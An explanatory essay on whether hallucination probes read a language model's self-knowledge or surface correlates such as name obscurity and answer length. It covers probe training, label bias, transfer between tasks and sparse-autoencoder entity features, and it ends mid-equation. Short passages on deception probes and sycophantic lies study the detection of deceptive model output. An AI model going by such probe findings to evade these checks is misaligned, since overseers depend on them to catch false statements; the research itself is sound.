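# Do hallucination probes read a model's self-knowledge or surface correlates of error?

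## What a hallucination probe is and what it could be reading

Large language models sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones, and researchers call these false statements hallucinations. A hallucination probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to estimate which parts of the text the model invented. Several groups have built probes that do this well. Some researchers conclude that language models carry internal information about what they do and do not know. Others suspect that the probes detect things that merely correlate with error, such as how obscure a name is.

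A version of this disagreement appears in the definitions of hallucination. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) defines it as fluent text that is factually wrong or unsupported by the available information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods, but mentions a common alternative that covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. With enough tries the model would presumably have hit the right date by luck. That answer would be true but no more grounded than the other three, so a detector of ignorance should flag it while a detector of falsehood should not. If hallucination means any fluent statement that is false or unsupported,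 a hallucination probe could be either kind of detector.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common surname may be a single token, while an unusual one may take three or four. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand entries, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector:

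h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector for one token after layer ℓ, called a hidden state or activation. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term comes from a block that processes each token's vector separately and often retrieves stored facts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the hidden state at any layer as the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers have added since. The sum therefore includes both the token itself, whether common or rare, and whatever the model has retrieved about the person it names. A probe that takes the sum as input can draw on either.

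### The probe and its score

The usual probe is linear, which makes it about as simple as a classifier can be. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compute for each token

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training means adjusting w and b on labelled text until invented tokens score high and the rest score low. The language model itself stays as it was.

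Obeso and colleagues apply their probe to the hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Since a name or date often covers several tokens, they give the whole entity the highest score of any of its tokens, called the span-max score. To make the labels, they had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, look up each name, date and citation on the web and mark whether it found support. These labels don't record whether the model under study knew the fact, so training rewards the probe for using any pattern in the hidden states that correlates with the label, whatever its origin.

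Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right answer. Suppose a model gives five answers, and the probe scores the two wrong ones 0.9 and 0.4 and the three right ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

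We can compute an AUROC for any score, including one from outside the model. If the two wrong answers concern the two people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, then ranking the answers by page views gets all six pairs right. That gives an AUROC of 1, higher than the probe's, without using any information from inside the model.

A probe can also decode information from a hidden state even if the model's later layers never use that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method, because a probe's success shows that the hidden states correlate with some property but not whether that property affects the model's output.

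### Four candidates and one example

Barez and colleagues warn that a probe meant to detect a word's part of speech may in fact detect how frequent the word is, because the two go together. A hallucination probe has at least four candidates of this sort, and a single example can separate most of them. Ferrando and colleagues tested models on basketball players, among them LeBron James and an invented player called Wilson Brown. Imagine that a model writes three sentences:

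- "LeBron James was born in Akron." This is true.
- "Wilson Brown was born in Dayton." There is no such player.
- "LeBron James was born in Cleveland." This is false, though tempting, since James played for Cleveland for many years.

The table lists what a probe would do with each sentence, depending on what it has learned to read.

| What the probe reads | Akron | Dayton | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|
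| Public correlate | passes | flags | passes |
| Entity familiarity | passes | flags | passes |
| Fact-level knowledge signal | passes | flags | flags only if the model cannot recall Akron |
| Truth signal | passes | flags | flags |

A public correlate is any feature associated with error that an observer can see without access to the model, such as the popularity of a name, the rarity of its tokens, its length, its position in the text or the type of question. James is among the most famous athletes alive and Wilson Brown has no public record, so a probe that reads fame passes the Akron sentence and flags the Dayton one. It also passes the Cleveland sentence, which has the same famous name, the same form and a better-known city. Although the probe takes its input from inside the model, a person with a search engine could make the same judgments.

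Entity familiarity is an internal signal that the model recognises a name, whether or not it can state correct facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 models that behave roughly like this. Familiarity and fame give identical results on the three sentences, but they differ for a player who became famous after the model's training data ended, because the model would not recognise the name. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes cases in which Claude recognises a name but has nothing else stored about the person. The internal feature for known entities can then switch off the model's default refusal, and the model makes up an answer.

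A fact-level knowledge signal is narrower. It indicates that the model can recall a particular fact about the entity. If the model never learned where James was born and wrote "Cleveland" because it associates that city with him, the signal is absent and the probe flags the Cleveland sentence. If the model wrote "Cleveland" but answers "Akron" when asked directly, the signal may well be present, and the probe would then miss the error.

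This last kind of error is common in some settings. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidate scientists, and asked separately about the facts that decide the choice. One Claude configuration answered both of the separate questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of all its errors. *HACK* (2025) likewise divides hallucinations into those that come from missing knowledge and those that a model produces despite having the knowledge.

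A truth signal is an internal signal that a statement is true, separate from whether the model recalled it from memory. It is the only candidate that would catch the error in the Cleveland sentence however it arose, and the one most people would hope a product called a "hallucination detector" uses.

### Which of these is self-knowledge

Self-knowledge here means an internal signal that tracks what this particular model knows, so the signal changes when that knowledge changes, even if the text stays the same. A model "knows" something if it can produce the correct answer from its own parameters.

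Suppose we take two copies of a model, train one further on a few hundred invented articles that all say Wilson Brown was born in Dayton, and then give both the same sentence about him. The name's length, tokens and Wikipedia page views (zero) are the same for both copies, so a probe that reads only these public correlates gives both the same score. A familiarity signal should differ, because only one copy was trained on articles about him. A fact-level signal should differ too, because only that copy can complete the sentence as the articles do. Under the definition, familiarity and fact-level signals therefore count as forms of self-knowledge, and public correlates do not. Familiarity is the weaker form, because a model can be familiar with a name and still get the birthplace wrong.

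Ferrando and colleagues use "self-knowledge" in a related way, for a model's internal representations of its own capabilities. They add that a model's awareness of which entities it can recall facts about need not imply other forms of self-knowledge. The definition above does not require introspection, so a probe could find self-knowledge in a model that cannot report it, because the report comes from the classifier. Barez and colleagues discuss a stronger idea, the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model interpreting itself can access internal variables that outside observers cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. They find the evidence for it mixed.

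A truth signal is different because it is about the statement rather than the model. In the thought experiment, the copy trained on the invented articles can now recall a birthplace for Wilson Brown, so its fact-level signal should switch to "known". But the player still doesn't exist, so a strict truth signal would go on flagging Dayton. It is hard to see how a model could have such a signal when everything in its training supports Dayton. In practice, a truth signal could amount to little more than agreement with the rest of what the model has stored, though that is still more than a signal that the model has recalled something.

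A model can also make a true statement without knowing that it is true, as when it guesses the birthplace of an obscure player and happens to be right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on false recall, in which a model draws on a stored association and gets the answer wrong. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because his name occurs so often near "Chicago" in training text. The paper argues that such errors arise through the same internal process as correct answers, and that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations. If this is right, a probe can detect real self-knowledge and still be bad at telling true statements from false ones.

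### Popularity as confound and cause

Popularity is the most awkward of the public correlates because it is both a confound and a cause of knowledge. A model can complete the sentence about James because its training text mentions him constantly. Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that after the first stage of training, on a large body of text, a model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of them. Rarity in the training text therefore causes ignorance, but popularity also has publicly visible signs, such as page views or a familiar spelling, and these correlate with error whether or not a probe has any access to what the model has stored.

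A probe will correlate with popularity whether it reads knowledge or fame. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) prompted models to judge statements, without using a probe, and sorted the statements into 20 bins by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects and objects. Detection improved with popularity, with a correlation of 0.574. The paper interprets this as a sign that detection depends on how much knowledge a model holds, which is plausible, but a model that judged by fame might produce the same trend.

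*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) proposes a sharper test. If familiarity is a readout of exposure, meaning how often a name occurs in the training text, then its score should rise steadily with the logarithm of popularity. A real familiarity signal should pass this test, but a table of page views would pass it perfectly, so a correlation with popularity is not enough to show that a score reflects the model's familiarity with a name. The informative comparisons hold popularity fixed while the model's knowledge varies.

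### What depends on the answer

Obeso and colleagues tested a system that stops writing and declines to answer as soon as any token's probe score passes a threshold. If the probe reads only correlates of error, such a system will let through confident errors about familiar subjects, including the Cleveland sentence, because claims about James get low scores. It will also cut off correct sentences about obscure subjects, such as the birthplace of a reserve who played a single season in the 1950s. The first failure is probably worse, since people seldom check a claim about someone they have heard of.

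An overall AUROC can hide this. Cheang and colleagues put 12,293 factual questions to LLaMA-3-8B and got 8,787 wrong answers. They classified 1,406 of these as relying on a strong but misleading association with the subject, like the one between Obama and Chicago, and the other 7,381 as not. A probe that ranked all 7,381 of those errors above every correct answer, but performed at chance on the 1,406 misleading associations, would still reach an AUROC of 0.92.

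## Detection scores on long text and how far they transfer

Obeso and colleagues report that their linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for the best uncertainty measure that doesn't use a probe. So the hidden states contain useful information that the uncertainty measures miss. Whether the result is evidence of self-knowledge depends on which text they tested, how they labelled it and what else they compared the probe with.

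### Prompts and training

The prompts came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and LongFact++, a new set about ten times as large. The new prompts include 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 research questions that ask for references and 500 questions about landmark US court cases. Each question is followed by an instruction to include as many names, numbers, places and dates as possible, which pushes a model beyond what it can recall.

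Obeso and colleagues kept to landmark cases because models often refused to answer about less famous ones, and they discarded refusals from the biographies. The models therefore recognise most of the subjects, so a subject's fame, a public correlate of error, probably explains less of the detection scores here than it would in a set that mixed LeBron James with Wilson Brown. The details inside the answers, such as co-authors, page numbers and dates, still range from famous to very obscure.

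Claude 4 Sonnet gave each of these details one of three labels: "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated, and trained the probe to minimise

loss = (1 − ω) · Σ w · BCE(each token) + ω · Σ BCE(highest-scoring token of each entity)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln(p) where the label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) where it is not, so it is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The weight w is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. Suppose a model invents the phrase "born in 2002", in which only the last token, "02", is wrong, and the probe scores that token 0.9 and the three before it 0.1. The first part of the loss charges 2.3 (before weighting) for each of the three harmless tokens. The second part, the span-max term, charges 0.1 for the whole phrase. The factor ω rises from 0 to 1 during training,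 so the probe begins with feedback on every token and ends by concentrating on the telling ones. (The span-max rule also favours long entities, which have more chances at a high score.)

### Scores and baselines

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings. The model writes ten continuations, another model groups those that mean the same thing, and the score is high if there are many groups of similar size.

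| Test text | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (one-line answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data did not include HealthBench or MATH. The last column is harder to interpret because LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable matrices to the layers below the probe, so training changes the hidden states as well as the classifier that reads them. A LoRA probe therefore measures how well a model can learn to spot hallucinations, while a linear probe measures what the unmodified model already represents.

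LoRA training also sometimes changed what the model wrote. In a few examples, which Obeso and colleagues call anecdotal, the adapted Llama gave an answer and then said it could not confirm that answer. Since the training rewarded detection, not caution, the model's output may be able to draw on whatever the probe reads. But adapters trained with similarly light constraints won only 34% of comparisons with the original model on general requests, so the extra caution may be a side effect of broader damage to the model.

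The probes do better than uncertainty measures mostly on long text. On TriviaQA, with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy scores 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. In a long answer, uncertainty is a poorer guide to error because a model may be unsure of the next token only because the sentence could continue in many good ways.

Even the LoRA probe catches only about 70% of hallucinated entities in long text at a threshold that also flags 10% of supported ones. Given 200 hallucinated entities and 800 supported ones, it would catch about 140 and raise 80 false alarms. Obeso and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to test their system for declining to answer. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B went from answering 76% of the questions with 28% accuracy to answering 19% with 50% accuracy. Out of every 100 questions, its wrong answers fell from about 55 to 10 and its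 right answers from about 21 to 10.

The paper doesn't compare its probe with a classifier that sees only the text, or one that uses popularity or length, which is the comparison that matters most here. We therefore don't know how close to 0.87 a classifier could get from the text alone. The main baselines are entropy, semantic entropy and perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model gave its own tokens. An appendix adds a test in which the model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether one of its sentences contains a hallucination. One analysis helps a little, by showing that the probe does about equally well on people, dates, organisations and other kinds of entity, so it isn't merely flagging the kinds that models get wrong most often.

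The yes-or-no test reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The probe's advantage over this test does not establish that models know more than they report, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and the yes-or-no test used none. Obeso and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same labels to answer the question, but this helped little. That is puzzling whether probes read self-knowledge or surface correlates, since the fine-tuned models had access to both the text and their own hidden states. They concede that a better implementation might do better.

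Later work has the same gap. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained probes on the same annotations and raised the AUROC on LongFact from 0.90 with a linear probe to 0.95 with a small neural network, but they compared the probes only with entropy and perplexity. A more flexible probe can also fit surface patterns better, so the gain is little evidence of whether the probe reads self-knowledge or surface correlates of error.

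### When unverifiable counts as invented

In one of several checks on their labels, Obeso and colleagues had a human annotator look up 50 randomly chosen entities. The annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of them, but the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The annotator and Claude both relied on web search, so a real entity too obscure for either to find may count as an agreement.

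For a stricter check, the authors had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. The labelling pipeline caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. If 20% of the details in ordinary output are wrong, about 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would fall on correct details at these rates. The authors note that Wikipedia material is probably easier to verify than ordinary output, so the real figure could be higher. Using labels from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, changed the probes' AUROC by only about 0.01, but two Claude models may well make the same mistakes.

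These mistakes are probably not spread evenly across famous and obscure entities. The instructions told Claude to "be skeptical and cautious about highly specific or obscure claims", and to choose "Insufficient Information" if it could not recall the fact or find it in its sources. Since that label counts as hallucinated, a real county judge whom no searchable page mentions gets the same label as an invented one. The labels may therefore partly reflect how familiar Claude is with an entity.

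A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model writes 1,000 famous details and 1,000 obscure ones and gets exactly 80% of each right, so obscurity is unrelated to error. Suppose also that the annotator catches every error but wrongly flags 4% of the correct famous details and 28% of the correct obscure ones, an average of 16%, which is close to the measured rate. The annotator then labels 232 famous and 424 obscure details as hallucinated. A score that only separates obscure details from famous ones would reach an AUROC of 0.61 against these labels, but 0.50 against the truth.

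Random labelling errors usually lower a probe's score, but a bias against obscure entities can raise it. The same pipeline labelled the training text and the long test text, so a probe can learn to detect obscurity in training and be marked correct for it in testing. TriviaQA's labels come from known answers and avoid this bias, so the linear probe's score of 0.95 there shows that biased labels can't fully explain its performance. But TriviaQA is also an easier test, because Obeso and colleagues removed borderline cases by keeping only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

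### Reading text that another model wrote

A probe trained on one model can also score another model's writing. The detector model reads the finished text, and the probe takes the detector's hidden states as input. Obeso and colleagues did this with LoRA probes on five models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. The AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the detector's own. The source of the training text also mattered little. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's answers or on those of Llama-3.1-8B.

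When a probe on Mistral scores a paragraph written by Llama, the score can depend only on the paragraph's words and Mistral's parameters. The probe therefore cannot be detecting an internal sign that Llama was guessing. It must be using correlates of error available from the text, Mistral's own recognition of what the paragraph says, or both.

A model's hidden states may still hold self-knowledge despite this result. Models train on much of the same web text and so tend to know the same things, which makes the reader's recognition a good guide to the writer's. Their recognition would differ if the copy trained on the invented Wilson Brown articles wrote about him and the untrained copy read the result. Ordinary test sets probably contain few such cases, so a probe that reads the writer's knowledge and one that reads the reader's would get similar scores. But because the gap is small, a high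 score on a model's own text is weak evidence that the probe reads anything specific to that model.

Two patterns in the results favour recognition over public correlates. First, larger models make better detectors, perhaps because they know more. But their LoRA probes also have more trainable parameters, and the models may be better at picking up public correlates. Second, text by larger models is harder to judge. Obeso and colleagues suggest that it contains correct details that a smaller detector has never learned, but larger models' mistakes may also be subtler.

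A related task does have a text-only baseline. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, studied answers that models write from supplied documents, where a hallucination is a claim that the documents do not support. They trained linear probes on four observer models that read each document, question and answer but had written none of it. On 2,700 answers from six other models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, against 0.864 for the better of two conventional classifiers trained on the same text. Most of the detectable signal was therefore available without a large model's hidden states. The result may not carry over to LongFact, because the documents in this task contain the evidence and a detector does not need stored knowledge. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) likewise reports that an outside model's hidden states work at least as well as the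 writing model's own for finding where an invented passage begins.

### From long answers to short ones and to mathematics

Probes transfer better from long text to short text than the reverse. Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on TriviaQA when both were tested on TriviaQA. On long text, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC below those trained on long answers, however many short examples they had.

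Obeso and colleagues attribute this to differences in the data and conclude that training needs to include long text. This is reasonable, because a trivia answer is a single entity in a fixed position, while a long answer mixes dozens of kinds of claim. The labels also differ. Trivia labels compare an answer with a known correct one, whereas the long-text labels count unverifiable entities as hallucinated. A probe trained on trivia was not trained to flag real but unverifiable entities, so part of the 0.10 gap could come from the annotator's bias against them. Checking the long test set by hand would show how large that part is.

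The probes' transfer to MATH is harder to explain by fame or familiarity, since an algebra solution has few names to recognise. Obeso and colleagues take it as a sign that the probes detect correctness more broadly, but it could also come from their scoring method. With no entities to score, they gave each solution its highest token score, and a longer solution has more chances at a high score. If harder problems lead to longer solutions and more mistakes, length alone would explain some of the transfer.

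### Across tasks and citation fields

Other researchers have found much less transfer. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to predict whether Qwen 2.5 7B had answered correctly on seven question sets. Probes trained on any one of three sets of general factual questions also worked on the other two, but those trained on biology or mathematics questions did not transfer well to other tasks.

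They then compared the probes' weight vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal vectors, which are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for that, because two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so even 0.3 would be a real overlap. Training on the six other tasks did not close the gap on the seventh, and neither did a more elaborate probe that could route different inputs to different sub-probes.

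Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found a similar separation between the fields of a citation. They had models write references from memory, checked each field against a bibliographic database, and trained separate probes for title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a publication's identifier code) on Qwen2.5-32B. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own fields but were close to chance on the others, at 0.46 to 0.59.

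The title probe's failure on authors also suggests that it doesn't mainly detect a public correlate of error such as the paper's obscurity. All five fields belong to the same paper, so a probe that detected mainly obscurity should do fairly well on authors. The probe for the year, however, does best at the second of 64 layers, where the model has done little more than combine neighbouring tokens. That looks more like a surface pattern, perhaps that models guess some years wrongly more often than others. Transfer between fields also varies by model and was noticeably higher on Mistral-Small-24B.

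Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked at individual neurons instead of whole hidden states. Across five models and six domains, the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 between domains. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains, but two of the domains are classifying the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer is hardly a hallucination. The selection of neurons was also unstable. When it was repeated on the same domain with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons picked in either run were picked in both.

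### Why neither result settles the question

A probe can fail to transfer even when the model has a signal shared across datasets, because training picks whatever separates the training examples. If a trivia set contains a reliable shortcut, such as answer length, the probe will put weight on it and may then make errors on other data.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, make this argument using several kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, empirical facts and events in fiction. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of these kinds worked well on the others. But they scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. So the poor transfer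 between some kinds did not rule out a direction that works for all of them.

They also found a better way to compare probes. The plain cosine counts every dimension equally, including those along which the hidden states barely vary and which therefore cannot affect a prediction. Their version weights the dimensions by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

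Two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, with a plain cosine of −0.92. If the data have a variance of 1 along the first dimension and 0.0001 along the second, the cosine weighted by variance is 0.995, and the two probes rank nearly every example alike. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the plain cosine explained 56%. Low plain cosines like those Azizian and colleagues found are therefore poor evidence that two probes read different things, although the probes in that study did fail to transfer.

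Joint training may also succeed without finding a signal common to all tasks. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks, so a direction that works across tasks may be the sum of several task-specific ones. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. When they pushed the hidden states of a smaller Llama along the general direction, the model got slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while pushing along most of the task-specific directions made it slightly better.

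Surface features can hide a signal that transfers. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that deception probes restricted to a few well-chosen directions of variation in their training data did almost as well on the target data as probes trained on it. The unrestricted probes gave most weight to directions that seemed to encode surface features of the training set.

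Successful transfer is not reliable evidence of self-knowledge either, because both datasets may share a confound. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained to tell a small model's lies about geography from its honest answers also separated the two perfectly in science and history. There were only 12 facts per subject, and the AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, which suggests that some difference in form was present even in the earliest layers. The paper notes that the probe may have learned surface structure. Length is an obvious possible confound in hallucination data, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer in several datasets. Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.71 on their question-answering items but was close to chance on summaries.

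A test can expose a confound by reversing its link to the truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain sentences ("The city of Paris is in France") and tested them on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from the fourth to about the tenth layer were almost perfect on the plain sentences but ranked the negated ones almost exactly backwards. These probes had probably learned whether the city and country belong together, which makes a plain sentence true but a negated one false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

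The long-text tests contain no such reversal. Obscure details are probably wrong more often than well-known ones in LongFact, HealthBench and TriviaQA, so a probe that detected only obscurity would transfer among all three.

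## Known-entity and unknown-entity features, and what steering them does

Detection scores don't show whether a model uses what a probe reads, but a steering experiment by Ferrando and colleagues bears on this question. They found one direction for known names and another for unknown names in Gemma 2. They then steered the model by adding one of these directions to its hidden states during a run, and checked whether its answers changed. Adding the direction for unknown names made the model refuse almost every question. This is probably the best-known evidence that a language model has a signal of its own ignorance and acts on it. The strength of the evidence depends on what the direction responds to and how strongly they steered the model.

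### Sparse autoencoders

They found the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For a hidden state h it computes

a = JumpReLU(h · W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = a · W_dec + b_dec

where the W's and b's are learned weights. The list a has many more entries than h, and JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Each entry belongs to one row of W_dec, which is a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers call an entry together with its direction a feature, and say that the feature fires when the entry is above zero. Training minimises

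‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in a)

so the network learns to rebuild h accurately from only a few features at a time.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes trained without labels, and adds that its features may not be an exhaustive list. The lack of labels is useful here because a feature not trained to predict errors can't have learned a shortcut from error labels. A researcher choosing among thousands of features can still pick one that happens to fit a particular set of names, so the choice needs checking on new names.

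### How the search worked

Ferrando and colleagues used existing autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2, trained on the base model, which only continues text. They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

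Taking the labels from the model's own answers is a strength because they then reflect what this particular model knows. An obscure film that Gemma has memorised counts as known, whatever its page views. But Ferrando and colleagues point out that the labels can be wrong, because a model can guess an attribute of an entity it doesn't know, or know an entity but fail to recall the attributes they chose.

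Discarding the middle removes the cases where entity familiarity and a fact-level knowledge signal would differ, such as a player whose team the model knows but whose birthplace it doesn't. Without these cases, the data can be evidence of a feature that recognises names, but not that it tracks particular facts.

For each feature, they recorded how often it fired on the last token of a name. The separation score of a candidate known-entity feature is

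s = f_known − f_unknown

where f_known is the share of known names on which it fires and f_unknown the share of unknown ones. A feature that fires on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown names scores 0.8. Candidates for the unknown-entity feature get the same difference with the sign reversed.

They wanted a feature that works for every type of entity, so they ranked features by the lowest of their four scores (for players, films, cities and songs) and picked the top one. A feature that scores 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on cities ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

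In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rise until about layer 9 of 26 and then level off. The minimum over entity types also rises towards the middle layers, and Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B show a similar pattern. The model apparently has to combine the tokens of a name before the distinction becomes clear. But it would also have to combine them to detect that a sequence of tokens is new, so the layer where the distinction appears doesn't show whether the features track knowledge or novelty.

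Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the two top-scoring features on 800 held-out entities. The known-entity feature reached an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745. For a feature that is either on or off, the AUROC equals (1 + s)/2, where s is the separation score, so 0.745 corresponds to a score of about 0.49. Such a feature might fire on 55% of unknown names and 6% of known ones, which makes it a useful but far from reliable indicator of what the model knows.

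### Unknown names or unusual strings

Ferrando and colleagues' examples for the unknown-entity feature include the invented player Wilson Brown and altered versions of famous names: "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". A feature that responded only to odd strings would also fire on "Joordan". "Turquoise Submarine" is harder to explain that way, because both words are ordinary and the title looks wrong only to someone who knows "Yellow Submarine". Even so, the feature may be responding only to an unfamiliar sequence of tokens, not to the model's lack of facts about what they name. Most names that are new to a model are also names it has no facts about, so these examples can't distinguish the two explanations.

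Che and Li compared common and rare names for the same entity, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F" for a video game. The known-entity feature tends to be higher on the common name, so it seems to respond to the name rather than the entity. However, the model also answered more accurately when the question used the common name, by 11.2 percentage points over 500 pairs. The feature may therefore track how easily the model can recall facts from a particular name, which would be a kind of self-knowledge.

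A better test of whether the features track public fame used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. A recognition feature should treat these songs as unknown, however famous they are. The unknown-entity feature fired on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity feature fired on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. This is evidence that the features track the model's exposure, although the unknown-entity feature did not fire on almost half of the songs in each Gemma model. Some titles probably repeat older titles or common phrases, and Ferrando and colleagues say some may have been in the training data.

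They also tested whether the features just track how predictable a token is, since the last token of a famous name is easy to guess from the ones before it. On ordinary web text, they correlated each feature's activation with the probability the model had given the token. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.067, which they call negligible.

For the known-entity feature, the number is less reassuring than it looks. A feature that fires very rarely can't correlate strongly with anything. If it is on for a share f of tokens, and those tokens are d standard deviations more predictable than the rest, the correlation is

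r = d · √(f(1 − f))

Gemma 2 2B's known-entity feature fires on 0.6% of tokens, so a difference in predictability of one standard deviation between those tokens and the rest would give a correlation of only 0.077. The measured correlation of 0.067 corresponds to a large difference, about 0.87 standard deviations (treating the feature as on or off). If low predictability drove the unknown-entity features, their correlations with predictability should be negative, but all three were zero or slightly positive.

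Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, used another kind of control. They asked Llama 3 8B questions about real and made-up entities in eight categories, including proteins, airports and celebrities, and read the hidden state at the end of each question. A classifier trained to tell real from made-up on protein questions was right 91% of the time on cultural ones. One trained on medical questions was right only 50% to 58% of the time on most other categories. They then trained a classifier on questions that name an entity but require no facts about it, such as asking for the last letter of "Marie Curie". That classifier was close to chance on the original questions.

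Ardoin and colleagues conclude that their method detects how the model responds to a request for facts, not simply whether the name is known. Their control is evidence against string novelty as the explanation, since "Marie Curie" is equally familiar in any question. But the hidden state at the name could still hold a novelty signal that later tokens pick up only when the question calls for facts. The control is therefore stronger evidence about the end of the question than about the name token, where Ferrando and colleagues found their features.

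### Adding and removing the directions

The steering experiments used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained further to follow instructions and which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases about lacking access to information. They then repeated the questions while changing the hidden states as follows:

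h ← h + α · d

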